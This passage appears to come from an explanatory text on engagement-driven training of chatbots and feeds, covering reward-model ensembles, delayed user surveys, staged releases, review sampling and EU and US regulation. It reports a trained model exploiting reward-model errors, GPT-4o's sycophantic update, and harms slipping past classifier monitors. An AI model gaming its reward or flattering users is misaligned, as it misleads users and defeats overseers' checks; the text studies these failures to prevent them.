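Here $\bar r$ is the average score, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation across the models, and $k$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose one answer averages 2.0 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and another averages 1.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2. With $k = 1$, their cautious scores are 0.5 and 1.4, so the second answer ranks higher.

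LinUCB does the opposite and adds a bonus for uncertainty. Exploring makes sense when a user's reaction to the output will correct a mistaken estimate. During training against a reward model, users never see most of the answers, so a mistaken score can go uncorrected and the model being trained can learn to exploit it.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested cautious scoring in a version of Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiment with a quarter of the labels wrong. Cautious scoring almost eliminated over-optimisation when the system picked the best of many answers, and did the same with PPO when combined with a small KL penalty. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?*, because their reward models often shared the same errors and so all gave high scores to some bad answers.

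In Meta's case, five reward models trained on the same heart reactions would probably all have learned that goodbyes attract hearts, so the penalty would have been close to zero. The penalty also discourages unusual answers, including good ones for people with uncommon needs.

### Asking people later

Changing the training target can remove errors that cautious training can't. Facebook tried this, as Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) reported in the New York Times article *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*. The company surveyed users on whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", trained a model to predict their answers, and demoted posts that the model predicted users would call bad.

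The first version reduced the visibility of objectionable posts, but people opened Facebook less often. The team then tried a weaker demotion that covered more posts. This left more objectionable material in the feed than the first version had, but it didn't reduce visits or time spent, and Facebook approved it. The survey gave the company a better target, but the company gave up part of the improvement to protect its old target of visits and time spent.

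*Focusing on the Long-term* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured a longer-run outcome in search advertising. Two groups of users saw different ads for a while, and then both saw the same ones. Any remaining difference in how often they clicked came from what they had learned earlier. People who had seen poor ads had learned to ignore ads. The team built a model to predict this later effect from early measurements, and Google used the findings to halve the ad load on its mobile search pages. Staff made that decision, not an automatic feedback loop. A company could use the same kind of prediction as a reward, though it would still be a proxy.

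Collecting enough delayed answers requires asking many people. By the formula used earlier for A/B tests, detecting a rise from 10% to 11% in the share of users who regret their time on a product takes about 14,400 responses in each group. If 4.4% of people respond, the company has to ask about 330,000 people per group.

Non-response can also bias the result. Suppose 20% of users regret the time they spent, and 2% of them answer the survey, compared with 5% of everyone else. Of 10,000 people asked, 40 who regret the time and 400 who don't will respond, so only 9% of respondents report regret. Asking a million people would give the same 9%. The company can reweight responses by age or past use, but that doesn't help if regret makes people less likely to answer.

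A rating collected a week after a conversation would reach Composer's developers about 34 updates later, when they have already replaced the model it describes. The rating would still help them decide whether the training is heading in a good direction, even if it came too late to train the next checkpoint.

### Releasing in stages

A company can release a new version to perhaps 1% of users, then 10%, and check for problems at each stage before releasing it to everyone. Besides the metric it wants to raise, the company tracks *guardrail metrics*, such as complaints, factual errors and requests to delete an account. It doesn't optimise these, but it can block or reverse an update if they get worse.

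Choosing the right guardrails matters as much as having them. Visits to Facebook served as a guardrail against the survey-based ranking. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists how often people open the app and how long minors spend on it at night among the signs of compulsive use that TikTok disregarded. An engagement team might count a rise in either as a success.

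A *stop rule* sets in advance how much a guardrail may worsen before the release halts. Without one, staff who want to launch can explain away a bad result. However, too many sensitive rules cause false alarms. If a team watches 20 independent metrics and halts whenever one looks worse at the usual 5% level, a harmless update has a 64% chance of triggering a halt. Testing each metric at 0.25% lowers this to about 5%, but the test then needs nearly twice as many users to detect the same change.

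Once a rule triggers, the company can return to an earlier checkpoint. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o took about a day, and Composer could go through almost five updates in that time. After the rollback, the logs still hold reactions to the faulty version, so the next round of training can bring the fault back unless the team removes or reweights those reactions. The earlier checkpoint may also have a milder form of the same problem, as OpenAI found with its March version.

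### Faults that users like

An A/B test that measures users' approval can't detect a fault that users approve of, as GPT-4o's April update showed. If extra flattery raises the share of answers with a thumbs-up by 4 percentage points, and mistakes that users notice lower it by 1, the test correctly shows a gain of 3 points. A larger test would measure that gain more precisely but still wouldn't reveal the flattery.

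The random assignment is still useful because the team can take answers from both groups and have someone other than the user check their accuracy, without knowing which version produced them. OpenAI's promised sycophancy tests serve a similar purpose, because the score doesn't depend on whether the user enjoyed the answer.

Approval tests also usually compare a version with the one just before it, and Meta's limit on how far a new character model may beat the old one does the same, so small losses can accumulate. Suppose a chatbot starts with 90% accurate answers and loses 0.2 percentage points in each of ten updates. Detecting one of those losses takes about 360,000 checked answers per version. Detecting the whole 2-point fall takes about 3,600 per version, but that comparison is possible only if some users still have the original version.

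Companies sometimes keep a *long-term holdout*, a randomly chosen group of users who stay on an old version for months. The comparison between this group and users given the new version should include everyone originally assigned to either, even those who have since left. Otherwise, a new version that drives away its unhappiest users will seem to have made people happier. A holdout can still miss changes that reach both groups, such as publishers writing angrier posts.

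People in the holdout may also miss real improvements, which can be serious when those improvements protect users. According to *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (Carville and Mekelburg, 2026), in 2021 TikTok withheld a new safety feature from 10% of its American users, about 15 million people, to see whether the feature reduced time on the platform. The feature was meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects.

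Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who killed himself in February 2022, was one of the users without the feature. Reddick (2026), in *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users*, reports that TikTok's internal review found he had watched more than 7,500 videos in his last two weeks, 73% of them on themes of sadness or personal struggle. This doesn't show that the feature would have saved him, and TikTok denies that its tests make the platform less safe for users without it. But a company can look for drift without withholding protection by leaving minors out of the holdout and giving everyone else in it any new safeguards, while keeping them on the old ranking model.

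### How many conversations would someone have to read?

Some harms don't appear in any metric until someone reads the conversations. Suppose an update introduces a new harm in 1 of every 10,000 conversations. The chance that a random sample of $n$ conversations contains at least one case is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^n$$

Reviewers who read 2,000 conversations have about an 18% chance of finding at least one case. They would need to read about 30,000 for a 95% chance, and even then they may find only one, which they could easily mistake for an isolated error. For a 95% chance of finding at least three, they would need to read about 63,000.

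A company that wanted 95% confidence for every update would face very different workloads depending on how often it updated the system:

| Time between updates | Reviews needed per day |
|---|---|
| 5 hours | 144,000 |
| 1 day | 30,000 |
| 1 week | about 4,300 |
| 30 days | 1,000 |

At two minutes per conversation, 144,000 reviews would take 4,800 hours, or the full working day of 600 people.

Automated review can greatly reduce the number of conversations a person must read to find a harm, provided the classifier can detect that harm. Suppose a classifier is run on a million conversations, 100 of which contain the harm, and it flags 90% of the harmful ones and 1% of the rest. Fewer than 1% of the roughly 10,000 flags would be correct, but a person would need to read only about 330 flagged conversations, chosen at random, to have a 95% chance of finding a case.

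The saving comes from the classifier being 90 times as likely to flag a harmful conversation as a harmless one. If it flags only 1% of cases of a new kind of harm, the same rate as for harmless conversations, the flagged conversations are no more informative than a random sample, and below 1% they are less informative. Some of the conversations that people review therefore need to be chosen at random. The team should also not use the same classifier as a reward, because training would then favour harms that it misses.

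Slower releases reduce the number of reviews without relying on a classifier, but they make the training data less fresh. A company could compromise by training every few hours and sending most checkpoints to a small group of users, with a full review before one goes to everyone. It could also pool reviews over a week, assuming that a bad habit will persist from one checkpoint to the next. At a million conversations a day, about 700 people might encounter the harm during that week. That may well be acceptable if the harm is a needless goodbye, but not if it is encouragement to commit suicide.

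### What the law requires

Regulators have begun to examine these feedback loops, mostly through their effects. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places its strictest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains that Article 34 requires these platforms to assess systemic risks, including how their recommender systems influence those risks. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks through reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. Article 38 requires them to offer a feed without profiling, which lets users avoid the personalised ranking but doesn't change what that ranking optimises.

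In February 2026, the European Commission found that TikTok had breached the DSA through infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its highly personalised recommender. In July, it reached a similar view of Instagram and Facebook, according to NL Times' *Addictive design* (2026). In November, the Commission addressed the feedback loop itself. The more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it TikTok recommends, even when it concerns sadness, isolation or body image, according to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*.

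All these findings are preliminary, and TikTok can contest the evidence. If the Commission confirms a violation, it can fine the company up to 6% of its annual global revenue. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users explicitly say they want instead of signals such as viewing time. This would change the recommender's target as well as the features around it.

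The TikTok case also shows how a company can monitor the wrong thing. TikTok uses "dispersion" models to avoid long runs of similar videos, and these models apply to videos that don't break its rules. But Isola found that the company supported its risk rating with figures on removals of videos that do break them. Those figures can't show whether users still get runs of videos on the same sad theme.

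American law on companion chatbots mostly regulates what they say and disclose. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) report in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* that such laws were in effect in New York, California and Hawaii by September 2026. California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025) requires operators to maintain and publish a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, and to tell users that a chatbot is artificial if they might reasonably think otherwise. Operators must also remind known minors at least every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

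The California law doesn't mention engagement or training. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an earlier draft included a duty to take reasonable steps to prevent a chatbot from "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". That clause would have conflicted directly with a reward for longer conversations or return visits.

Other states have gone further. Washington and Oregon restrict manipulative engagement techniques, as Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) notes, and both laws take effect on 1 January 2027. So does a New York law banning a dozen kinds of "unsafe" companion features for under-18s. Its penalties could include shutting down the chatbot and destroying data, according to Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). These rules apply to behaviour, however the model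 learned it. A developer could still train on return visits but would have to keep the banned techniques from emerging.

California's 2024 law on addictive feeds instead restricts feeds for minors that select posts using information about the user or their device, with some exceptions. A trade group has challenged the law in court. It would cover a feed that ranked posts by their predicted benefit to a child as well as one that ranked them by predicted clicks. New York has a similar law, whose duties begin 180 days after the attorney general issues final rules.

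| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Does it reach the training objective? |
|---|---|---|
| EU DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | In force | Indirectly, if reducing a risk requires a different objective |
| California's companion chatbot law | In force | No |
| California and New York laws on addictive feeds | Enacted | No, they restrict personalised ranking for minors |
| Washington and Oregon chatbot laws | Take effect on 1 January 2027 | Indirectly, by restricting behaviour that engagement training may produce |
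| New York's ban on unsafe chatbot features | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Indirectly, for the same reason |
| EU KIDS Act | Proposed | Partly, for recommendations to children |

The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, comes closest to regulating the objective. Martin reports that it would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children. Smalley (2026) explains in *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law* that the act still needs the support of the European Parliament and member states. Much would depend on how regulators interpreted "solely", because a platform could add a survey prediction with a weight of 1% and leave its ranking almost unchanged.

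Regulators would need the ranking formula to check such a weight, but they can examine effects without it. A Commission official said the TikTok investigation had enough information without the exact algorithm.
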